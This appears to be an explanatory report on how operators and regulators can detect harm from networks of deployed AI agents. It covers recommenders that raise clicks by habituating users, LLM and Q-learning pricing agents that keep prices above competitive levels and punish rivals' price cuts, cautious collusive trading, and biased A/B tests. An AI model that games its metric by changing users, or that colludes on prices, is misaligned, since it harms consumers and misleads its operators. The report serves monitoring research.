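# Detecting when deployed networks of AI agents meet their metrics and harm their surroundings

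## What a performance metric shows and what it leaves out

A recommendation agent is a program that decides which videos, posts or products each user of a service sees. A pricing agent sets a seller's prices and adjusts them as conditions change. A trading agent buys and sells assets such as shares. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, others learn from data which actions get good results, and some of the newest run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The companies that operate these agents judge them all by numbers such as clicks, profit or returns. Each number is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants.

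These agents rarely act alone. Several news apps compete for the same readers, sellers' programs react to each other's prices, and many trading programs send orders to the same exchange. All of them can score well while their combined effect leaves readers, buyers or the market worse off. The scores don't show this harm, so detecting it also requires measuring the surroundings.

### What operators track

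A typical recommender estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each candidate item and ranks the items by that estimate, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026). The social network X ranks its main feed this way. A model uses each user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of each kind of response to a post, PPC Land reports in *X's algorithm source code drops*. The post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions, according to *X algorithm*, xAI's documentation for the code. X had released an earlier version of the code when it was still called Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described that release as the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. It also cautioned that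 a post's reach can't be worked out from its score, because users react to the ranking and their reactions then change it.

Company accounts contain similar numbers. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported 3.64 billion people using its apps daily, 10% more ad impressions than a year before, a 14% higher average price per ad and 26% more revenue. It told investors that its ad models had contributed to an 8.3% rise in clicks on Facebook ads, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. A year earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had credited AI recommendations with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*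 (2026) reports that in February 2026 a lawyer showed Zuckerberg a 2015 email with a goal of raising time spent by 12%, and he answered that Meta no longer has such goals. Meta's headline figures cover what people do on the service and what advertisers pay, but not how users fare, though Meta may well hold other data on that.

The metric for agents that sell or trade is usually some form of profit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace in which each business tells its sales agent to maximise its profit margin. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes trading algorithms that pursue profit for the firm that runs them.

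### Agents that affect one another without communicating

An *agent network* is a set of automated decision-makers that act in a shared environment and affect one another, whether or not they exchange messages. Suppose one petrol station's pricing agent lowers its price and drivers switch to it from the station across the road. The second station's agent registers fewer sales and lowers its price too, although neither agent has sent the other a message. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that LLM agents acting independently on one environment are coupled through it.

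Lee and colleagues use a narrower definition, reserving the term "AI agent society" for large populations of agents that reason for themselves under shared rules. They exclude trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy and groups of two or three agents that negotiate a price. This definition suits the study of agents as a society, but it is too narrow for detecting harm, because two sellers are enough to keep a price high and a fixed rule can move a market as surely as a learned one.

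The wider definition also fits current practice better. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. Agents that share an audience or market can form a network without anyone deciding to connect them.

Emergent strategies make these networks hard to oversee. An *emergent strategy* is a pattern of joint behaviour that no one specified and that arises from the agents' learning or interaction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, similarly uses "emergent" for behaviours, goals and capabilities that the individual agents lack. Testing agents one at a time will therefore miss some failures. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025)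 warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, even when one organisation controls them all. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors that do little damage in isolation can compound across a network.

### Metric, state and value

In a simple model, the state is everything the agents share and can change, such as users' tastes, the content on offer, price levels, and the number of buyers ready to trade. Agent i receives a score M_i(actions, state), which depends on all the agents' actions and the current state. Together, those actions also change the state, which affects later scores. The people affected care about W(state), the value to them of the resulting conditions. Performance monitoring tracks M_i, but W may rise with M_i, fall as M_i rises, or be unrelated to it.

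The model simplifies two existing formalisms. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. It assumes that the rules by which the environment changes and gives rewards stay the same whatever policy the agent follows. This assumption fails after deployment, because people, institutions and other programs adapt to the agent. The paper argues that the right description is then a Markov game, in which the choices of several players jointly determine how the state changes. De Pasquale and colleagues use terms from control engineering to describe each user as having an internal state, such as a taste, and an output, such as a click. Recommended content changes the state, but the recommender receives only the output.

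An invented example shows how far an agent's metric can diverge from its effect on users. A news app offers calm items and alarming items. Users click on calm items 10% of the time and on alarming items at a rate of 8% + 8% × x, where x is the share of users habituated to alarm. At the start x is 0.30, so alarming items have a click rate of 10.4%, slightly higher than calm ones, and an agent that chooses items by click rate shows the alarming ones. Each week of alarming items raises x by a tenth of the difference between x and 1.

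| Weeks of alarming items | Share of users habituated (x) | Click rate, alarming items | Click rate, calm items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10.4% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 11.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 76% | 14.0% | 10% |

In ten weeks the click rate has risen by more than a third, entirely because the readers have changed. If x had stayed at 0.30, the click rate would have stayed at 10.4%. The agent has become no better at matching items to readers, but an operator who watches the click rate sees only success. A comparison with calm items would seem to confirm that success, since the lead over them has grown from 0.4 percentage points to about 4. The change in the readers is a *self-induced shift*, meaning a change in the data an agent sees that is caused by the agent's own earlier actions. Researchers have built experiments to test which learning methods exploit such shifts.

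The agent in the example produces this result without planning ahead, just by picking whatever draws more clicks this week. This matters in practice because De Pasquale and colleagues report that predicting and ranking is the standard approach, while recommenders based on reinforcement learning, which can optimise for later rewards, remain largely experimental.

The example becomes a network if we add a second app that serves the same readers and has shown them only calm items. If its agent tries an alarming item in week ten, it gets a click rate of 14.0% on the first day and switches to alarming items. The first app's choices have changed which items get more clicks on the second app, and neither company's figures include x.

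An *environment indicator*, meaning a measurement of the world the agents act on, could supply the missing number, perhaps through a regular survey of readers. But x alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong. If the items were chess problems instead of alarming stories, and the change in readers were skill instead of habituation, the same table would describe people who had learned something. Whether the change is bad depends on W, which in turn depends on what the people concerned would say about it.

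*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes work by Anwar and Hardt that distinguishes what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests, and shows how a recommender can exploit the difference. The paper also describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. A rising metric is therefore weak evidence about W in either direction.

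### Outcomes in which everyone loses, and outcomes in which operators gain

Some bad outcomes hurt everyone, including the operators. Reid and colleagues recall that investigators named algorithmic trading as one contributor to the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion of US share value. A few traders may profit from a crash, but trading firms as a group have little to gain from such an unstable market. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators who shift towards formats and topics known to produce engagement. If most of them dislike making that material, but each would lose too much by being the first to stop, the competition leaves them all worse off. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' agents overbook in response. Each system meets its objective,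 but tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

Experiments with LLM agents have produced milder versions. In *GovSim*, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues that Reid and colleagues summarise, LLM agents with neutral instructions shared a fishery or a pasture and in most rounds exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the agents received only correct evidence about their environment and their individual responses were useful, but together they still left capacity unused. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), more sophisticated agents did better or worse depending on the ratio of capacity to population. Each agent decided at every step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how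 many other agents there were. These simulations use simple payoffs, so they show that such failures can happen but provide little evidence of how often they do.

When pricing agents settle on prices above the competitive level, by contrast, Reid and colleagues observe that the companies deploying the agents typically benefit, while consumers and the integrity of the market are harmed. The operator of the invented news app also benefits for as long as clicks bring in money. If habituated readers eventually tire and leave, the operator is harmed too, so a case that benefits the operator at first can harm it later.

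The phrase "effects no stakeholder would choose" fits the crash and the race among creators but not high prices, since the sellers are stakeholders and would choose them. Investigators who start from the phrase will tend to overlook cases in which somebody profits. The usual classification by agents' goals partly guards against this. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, that depends on their not doing so. Habituation fits none of the three well, because the two news apps can profit from it without cooperating.

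Operators have an interest in finding outcomes that hurt them, even if none of them can end such an outcome alone, but they have much less reason to look for profitable outcomes that harm other people. The metric already shows success, the losses fall on people who don't appear in the operator's accounts, and a company that found the problem would have to give up income or explain why it had not. In a network, each operator can also correctly say that its own agent accounts for only part of the harm.

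Outside pressure exists, but it can come late. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over teen mental health and social media, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion. The resulting third-quarter charge was $9.89 billion, about 15% of that quarter's revenue. TheWrap reports that on the investor call the finance chief addressed the legal costs briefly and nobody returned to the trials behind them. A settlement does not establish what a recommender did to anyone, and Meta is a single operator, not a network of agents. Still, the case gives some idea of how long a company can report good metrics before a dispute about their side effects affects its accounts.

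### Terms for measuring the state

Experiments on a live service usually apply a change to some units, such as users or sellers, and compare them with the rest. *Interference* is the effect of one unit's treatment on other units' outcomes, which can distort the comparison. A *holdout* is a group that the operator keeps on an old or neutral policy for a long time as a baseline for comparison. In the invented example, a holdout of readers who saw only calm items for ten weeks would have stayed near the original level of habituation, unless they also used the second app.

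The *competitive benchmark* is the price or profit expected if each seller chose its best response to the others in a one-round game. The *collusion index* measures average profit on a scale from 0, the benchmark profit, to 1, the most the sellers could earn jointly. *Regret* is how much more an agent would have earned by choosing differently, given what the others did. Papers on recommendation mostly use "regret" for what a platform loses by recommending badly, but *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* uses it for what the user loses by following the recommendation.

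The combined effect of trading agents depends heavily on how similar they are. *Residual correlation* is the correlation between two agents' actions that remains after accounting for public information. A likely source is *monoculture*, in which many nominally independent agents use the same or closely related models. Reid and colleagues list monoculture among the main failure modes because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

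Any test built on these measurements will sometimes flag a harmless network. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the test flags, and a regulator needs to know it before acting on a flag.

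## How separate agents arrive at the same strategy

The two news apps in the invented example both ended up showing alarming items, although neither company planned this and their agents never exchanged a message. Experiments point to at least four ways separate agents can reach the same strategy. They can profit from changes they cause in their own users, learn to punish rivals that cut prices, make the same mistakes while learning, or run on a set-up that makes high prices easy to maintain. A monitor has to look for different evidence in each case. For instance, two sellers' programs may keep prices high because each would retaliate against a cut, or because both have stopped trying lower prices.

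### Raising the metric by changing the users

A recommender can improve its predictions of what users will click by learning more about them, but also by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads a program to change users in this way. They distinguish whether changing users would raise the metric from whether the training method would lead a capable program to do it. A method that rewards only immediate results should not lead a program to change users, since the benefits come later.

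The researchers built tests so simple that an agent would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that cooperates therefore accepts a loss now to improve its own later conditions, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted to detect. An agent trained to value only the current reward should always defect.

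Agents with ordinary training almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their learning settings. In large populations, agents now often cooperated. Those that had happened to cooperate in the previous round scored higher when the loop compared them, so it copied them. No agent needed to plan ahead, and the reward stayed the same throughout. A company that runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the ones with the most clicks performs a cruder version of this selection, although the researchers did not test that case.

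In a simulated news recommender, showing users an article on a topic raised their interest in it, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users more than ordinary ones did, but only once accuracy passed 60%. Because the effect of recommendations on users was built into the simulation, the results can't show how strong that effect is on a real service.

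A monitor that tracks only accuracy will miss this kind of strategy. It also needs to record who the users were and what they liked at the start, and measure how much both have changed since. Krueger and colleagues measured the two changes separately, which is useful because a service can also raise its click rate by driving away the users it predicts badly, without changing anyone's tastes.

The researchers also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that each inherits conditions that another created. It brought behaviour close to that of ordinary training in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. Apps with a common audience are in a partly similar position, because an app that habituates readers to alarm also raises its rivals' click rates. This may weaken selection for strategies that change readers. Weaker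 selection would not stop agents that show whatever draws more clicks today, as the two in the invented example do.

Research on *performative prediction* describes the same feedback mathematically. The 2020 paper that introduced the term, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, models the data as following a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the deployed model. A company that keeps retraining its model on the latest data may reach a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. The paper proves that retraining converges to such a point if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. A stable point can still be harmful. Once every reader in the invented example is habituated, alarming items get a click rate of 16% against 10% for calm ones, so an agent that shows only alarming items gets the most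 clicks from the readers it has habituated, and checking its predictions against fresh data would reveal no error.

### Learning to punish price cuts

Much of the research on pricing agents uses one simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products and buyers can also buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

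and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. A cheaper product attracts more buyers, but not all of them. The competitive price is about 1.47, which gives each seller a profit of 0.223. The price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92, which gives each seller 0.337.

As a formula, the collusion index is:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

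At an average profit of 0.30, the sellers have captured (0.30 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.68, of what they could gain by acting as a monopoly.

Holding the joint-maximum price is difficult because each seller can gain by breaking ranks. If one cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, its profit rises from 0.337 to about 0.41 and the rival's falls to about 0.19. The cut stops being worthwhile if it triggers a long enough period of low prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for the harshest punishment, a permanent return to competition. A seller will hold the high price only if it values a unit of next-round profit at no less than

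(profit from cutting − collusive profit) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

of a unit today. With the figures above, the threshold is about 0.39. If the rival detects a cut only half the time, the version of the formula for imperfect detection gives 0.56. Sellers that see each other's prices clearly therefore need less patience to keep them high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs can find such an arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p), each being the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s. The situation here consists of the prices that the sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

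Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × the highest Q in the new situation]

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. The programs were not told to collude, could not send each other messages and knew nothing about the market beforehand, yet they consistently reached prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the level that would maximize their joint profit. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

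Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs' high prices came from collusion, which economists define as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up. They let prices settle, then forced one program to cut its price. The rival punished the cut by lowering its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak shows why the test is necessary and high prices alone are not enough evidence. Some of their programs had no foresight and no memory of past actions, so they could not have learned to punish a rival, but they restricted output even more than programs that could.

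The evidence to look for is a dip and recovery in prices after one seller cuts its own. Ordinary price records may contain few examples, because sellers rarely cut prices once they have learned that others retaliate.

Q-learning is slow, which limits how far these results apply to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A seller that changed its price every hour would take about 34 years to get through 300,000 rounds. But prices began to rise much earlier than that, and a company could train its program in a simulated market first.

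LLM agents need far less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. According to Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, agents running on GPT-4 priced products in the two-seller logit market for 300 rounds. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit and given a record of recent rounds and short notes they had written for themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise without anyone designing the programs to collude.

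Seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions changed how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues also traced part of the effect to concern about price wars, which is at least compatible with the logic of punishment. But when Keppo and colleagues told pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it.

Companies have started using LLMs to set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a small shop where Anthropic let its model Claude set prices, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI for part of its domestic fares. They add that these deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so the evidence on LLM sellers comes from simulations. Field studies of petrol and rental markets concern older pricing software.

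### Making the same mistakes

Prices can also stay high because the agents have learned badly in the same way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In its main market, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them. Buyers want 1,000 units each round and will pay up to 0.36 per unit. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, so competition should push the price down almost to 0.10.

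One of the standard algorithms tested was UCB (upper confidence bound). It charges the price with the highest average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB agents competed for ten million rounds and still charged close to the maximum, at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the price ceiling (1).

A plausible explanation is that two copies of one rule tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each earns 130 when both charge 0.36, but only 50 when both charge 0.20. The high price looks better in every comparison the agents make, and neither learns that charging slightly less than its rival would bring in about 247. Keppo and colleagues mention research by Banchio and Mantegazza on this kind of "spontaneous coupling" between learning programs.

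A single agent can make a related mistake. Krueger and colleagues ran their cooperate-or-defect test on a Q-learning agent that valued only immediate reward and chose at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last choice, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned a reward of 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. It therefore attributed the effect of its previous choice to its current one.

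Regret helps to reveal such errors, but it doesn't separate them from learned punishment. Bichler and colleagues added up how much each UCB agent could have gained by changing its price while the other kept its price fixed. The total was 217, against a monopoly profit of 260 per round. But sellers that punish price cuts also show regret by this measure, because it takes the rival's behaviour as fixed. In the logit market, a seller at the joint-maximum price appears to give up about 0.07 per round by not cutting its price, although retaliation could cost it more than that. Forcing one agent to cut its price distinguishes the two cases. The cut loses money over the following rounds if the rival retaliates, but remains profitable until the rival adapts if both agents are mistaken.

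*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports both processes in simulated financial markets. Reinforcement-learning agents with private information about an asset's value trade alongside traders without it, whose orders add noise to the price. Large orders move the price towards the asset's true value and leave less profit for everyone who knows that value. The agents would earn the most as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could earn more by trading more while the others held back. They learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

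When there was little noise and prices reflected information poorly, the agents used *price-trigger strategies*. An unusual price showed that one agent had traded aggressively, and the others retaliated by trading aggressively for a while. The threat of retaliation fails in a noisy market because an unusual price no longer shows that any agent traded aggressively.

High profits still persisted in noisy markets, and in markets with efficient prices, because of what the paper calls *over-pruning bias*. If an agent loses money on an aggressive order through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of the order's value and stops placing it, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. If an order succeeds through good luck, the agent repeats it, and further results soon bring the estimate back down. Aggressive trading is more exposed to noise, so the agents discard it too often and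 come to trade cautiously.

The over-pruning bias can affect agents at different firms if they learn in the same way, just as a shared model can make their trades move together. A price-trigger strategy should produce bursts of heavy retaliatory trading after unusual price movements. Over-pruning should produce steadily cautious trading without these bursts, so an investigator looking only for retaliation would miss it.

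### How the set-up steers LLM agents

How a company connects an LLM to a market can matter as much as which LLM it uses. Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two pricing setups. Raw-history agents received a list of the last 100 rounds, including rivals' prices, and chose a price each round. Summary agents received only statistics on how each of their own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the system used these to draw a price each round.

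When raw-history agents competed in the winner-takes-all market, they kept prices so high that buyers received only 15% of the available surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what the goods cost to supply. With summary agents, prices fell quickly towards cost and buyers received 95%. One version of the summary agents had the same profit-focused instructions as the raw-history agents, so the instructions can't explain the whole difference.

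The researchers then changed the raw-history set-up one part at a time in the logit market, running each change five times, and found that the information agents could see affected prices much more than the form of their answers. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents issued probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the price index, which runs from the competitive price (0) to the joint-maximum price (1). Combining those two changes lowered the index further, and it was 0.13 in the full summary set-up.

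An agent that sees only its own results has to search for profitable prices. When a high price fails to sell, the agent shifts towards lower ones, and two such agents push each other's prices down. An agent that sees its rival's prices can match a high price and notice whether the rival sticks to it.

An agent can coordinate even with a simple fixed rule. One program in the experiments raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it by a step after every round without one. From the third round, a raw-history agent charged the same price. Since a tie counted as a sale, the program kept raising its price and the agent followed. Both reached the price ceiling by round 21 and stayed there for the rest of the run.

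Mixed set-ups produced a less stable pattern that Bichler and colleagues call *anchor-and-harvest*. One agent keeps its price high, or repeatedly returns to a high price, while another charges slightly less and takes the customers. In the mixed markets, the researchers had the summary agent set its price every round. When it could see its rival's price, both agents reached the top of the allowed range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history agent always charged the top price. The summary agent matched it two thirds of the time, charged one step less the rest of the time, and earned 66% of the total profit.

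When the researchers hid the rival's price, the summary agent still learned from its own sales that high prices worked. It now undercut the raw-history agent about three quarters of the time, and the raw-history agent occasionally cut its price to win customers back before returning to the top. The average price over the last 100 rounds was 0.26 instead of 0.356, still far above cost. Hiding rivals' prices thus has a different effect in a mixed market than among identical agents.

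Each mixed market ran only once, so these figures show what can happen but not how often. Results varied widely in other versions of the experiment. Three raw-history agents kept cycling between low and high prices, while four settled at the ceiling from round 74. A pair running on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also kept prices high, but when the model's reasoning was switched on, the raw-history agent took 96% of the profit.

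The same average price can come from two sellers holding their prices steady or from repeated rounds of anchoring and undercutting, which is why Bichler and colleagues recommend that regulators and platforms examine prices transaction by transaction. An investigator would also need to know what information each agent receives, since the model and its instructions alone don't determine how the agent will set prices.

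### How much protection differences between agents give

Most learning algorithms in these experiments ended up competing. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard algorithms in every possible pairing, with ten runs each. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm had reached the competitive range, as had five of the seven with it. PPO usually moved towards competition too, even though it explicitly maximises cumulative reward, so aiming for long-run profit is not enough to keep prices high. Later studies have also found that the high prices of Q-learning agents depend on how the agents explore, how their designers configure them and how similar they are to each other.

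However, agents can take a long time to reach competition. Pairs that learned only from their own results, or by reinforcement learning, took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned needed fewer than 10,000. A faster agent can profit while slower ones are still learning. Over 2,000 rounds against four of the standard algorithms, summary agents took 71–72% of total profit by undercutting them. Even without collusion, buyers in those markets kept less of the surplus (72–84%) than when summary agents competed with each other.

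Keppo and colleagues examined whether LLM agents still collude when the agents differ. They ran their main experiments ten times per condition with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and repeated some of them five times with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with equal data | 22% | 57% |
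| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | 10% | 36% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 7% | 42% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% | – |
| One LLM, one Q-learning agent | 2–8% | – |

Differences in patience and data weakened coordination in both models, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size barely weakened it, because the larger model took the lead and the smaller one followed. The GPT-5-mini pairs with unequal patience or data still charged more than the well-matched DeepSeek pairs. How much a given difference protects against coordination seems to depend heavily on the model.

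The same study reports that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But all three percentages are based on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand and costs. Compared with that price, the four-seller price was about 23% too high, the same margin as with two sellers. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so their price was roughly 15% too high. Prices never settled with five sellers, so coordination did become harder, but buyers gained less than the original percentages suggest.

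Lee tested mixtures of models in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four sellers used the same model, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

GPT's collusion index was negative because prices rose so high that many buyers left and profits collapsed. Its average price was 2.62, well above the joint-maximum price of 2.05 for four sellers. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs similarly got stuck at a price of 3.00. Since the index measures profit, it can fall below 0 when prices are too low, as in fierce competition, or far too high, so a monitor has to check the price as well.

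Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index of all, at 0.92. Only the market with one seller of each model, at 0.02, was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Buyers there did almost as well as under competition.

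The results depended heavily on where prices started and when the agents stopped adjusting them. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, higher than any other model's average opening price, and its prices stopped falling at a higher level. DeepSeek sellers paired with Gemini then undercut it by about six cents and earned more. This resembles anchor-and-harvest and means that the seller whose agent keeps prices high may profit least from them.

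Lee's data also show a limit of tests that force a price cut and check whether other agents punish it. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%, yet prices stayed high. A market like this could pass the test even though its buyers pay nearly as much as they would to a monopoly.

These results show that learning agents do not generally collude, and that some differences between agents make high prices harder to sustain. But they don't support relying on a variety of suppliers alone as a safeguard, because some mixtures kept prices as high as identical agents would. The outcome depended on which models interacted, what information each had and the starting prices. An investigator who tests each agent separately, or only against copies of itself, could therefore overestimate or underestimate the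 risk of high prices in the market.

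## Why A/B tests miss effects on the shared environment, and which experiments show them

Companies usually try out a change to a live service with an A/B test. They randomly give some users the current version (A, the control) and others the new one (B, the treatment), then compare the two groups' average results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in results must come from the new version.

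This reasoning assumes that one user's version has no effect on another user's results, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The assumption often fails in an agent network because users share creators, sellers and prices, and often a single model that learns from every user. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) points out that recommenders connect users through producers and sellers even when a company assigns each viewer to a version independently.

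### A good test result before a harmful release

Suppose a video app tries a ranking that favours newer videos. Users who get it like the fresher feed, which adds 2 points to their satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 100. Creators respond by making videos faster and less carefully, and the catalogue gets worse for everyone, including users who still have the old ranking. At full adoption this costs each user 5 points. If satisfaction starts at 60 and the loss grows in proportion to s, the share of users with the new ranking, then:

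satisfaction with the new ranking = 60 + 2 − 5s

satisfaction with the old ranking = 60 − 5s

| Share with the new ranking | New ranking | Old ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | – |
| 10% | 61.5 | 59.5 | +2 |
| 50% | 59.5 | 57.5 | +2 |
| 100% | 57 | – | – |

The test shows +2 whatever share of users is treated, but full release takes the average user from 60 to 57, a change of −3. Adding more users to the test only makes the company more certain of the +2. The shared loss lowers both groups' averages equally, so it disappears when the company subtracts one from the other.

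Interference can also make a change look beneficial when it only moves something from one group to the other. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the social media company Snap and elsewhere in which a platform promotes some creators, who then compete with the rest for the same viewers. If every promoted creator gains ten views and every other creator loses ten, the test shows a difference of 20 views, although promoting everyone would gain nothing. The paper cites research on advertisers' shared budgets in which interference distorted results by up to 230% of the effect's size.

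### Tests that end early and models that keep learning

Even a test without interference can end too soon. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that A/B tests typically last days, while users' habits can take months to change. People who keep seeing poor ads on Google's search page gradually stop clicking on ads. A short test with more ads could therefore show extra revenue and miss the later loss of clicks. Google found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the ads on its mobile interface by about half over two years. The researchers say this benefited both users and the business.

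Creators and sellers may need even longer to adjust. If the 5-point loss in the video example takes a year to develop, every test that ends within a week will show about +2, however well the company designs it.

Retraining during an A/B test causes a different problem. Companies usually train both versions on the same records of what users saw and how they responded, so each version learns partly from the other's choices. After full release, the new version learns only from its own choices and may behave differently than it did in the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

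*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in programs that choose an ad and bid for the space to show it. In the simulation, the reference was a model trained only on records of its own version's choices at full traffic. A model trained on both versions' records ended up about eight times as far from the reference as one trained only on its own version's half. Adding back the 22% of the other version's records in which both versions would have picked the same ad brought the second model slightly closer still, because it had more data to learn from.

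Their live trial provides much weaker evidence because it compared the models for only three days and one advertiser. The average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model and 9.73 for the model trained on shared records. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the model trained only on its own version's records was almost as far from the reference, at 10.74. The trial therefore can't establish how large the bias is on a real service.

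### The sleep reminders that kept people watching

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a recommender can learn the opposite of what a campaign's designers intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

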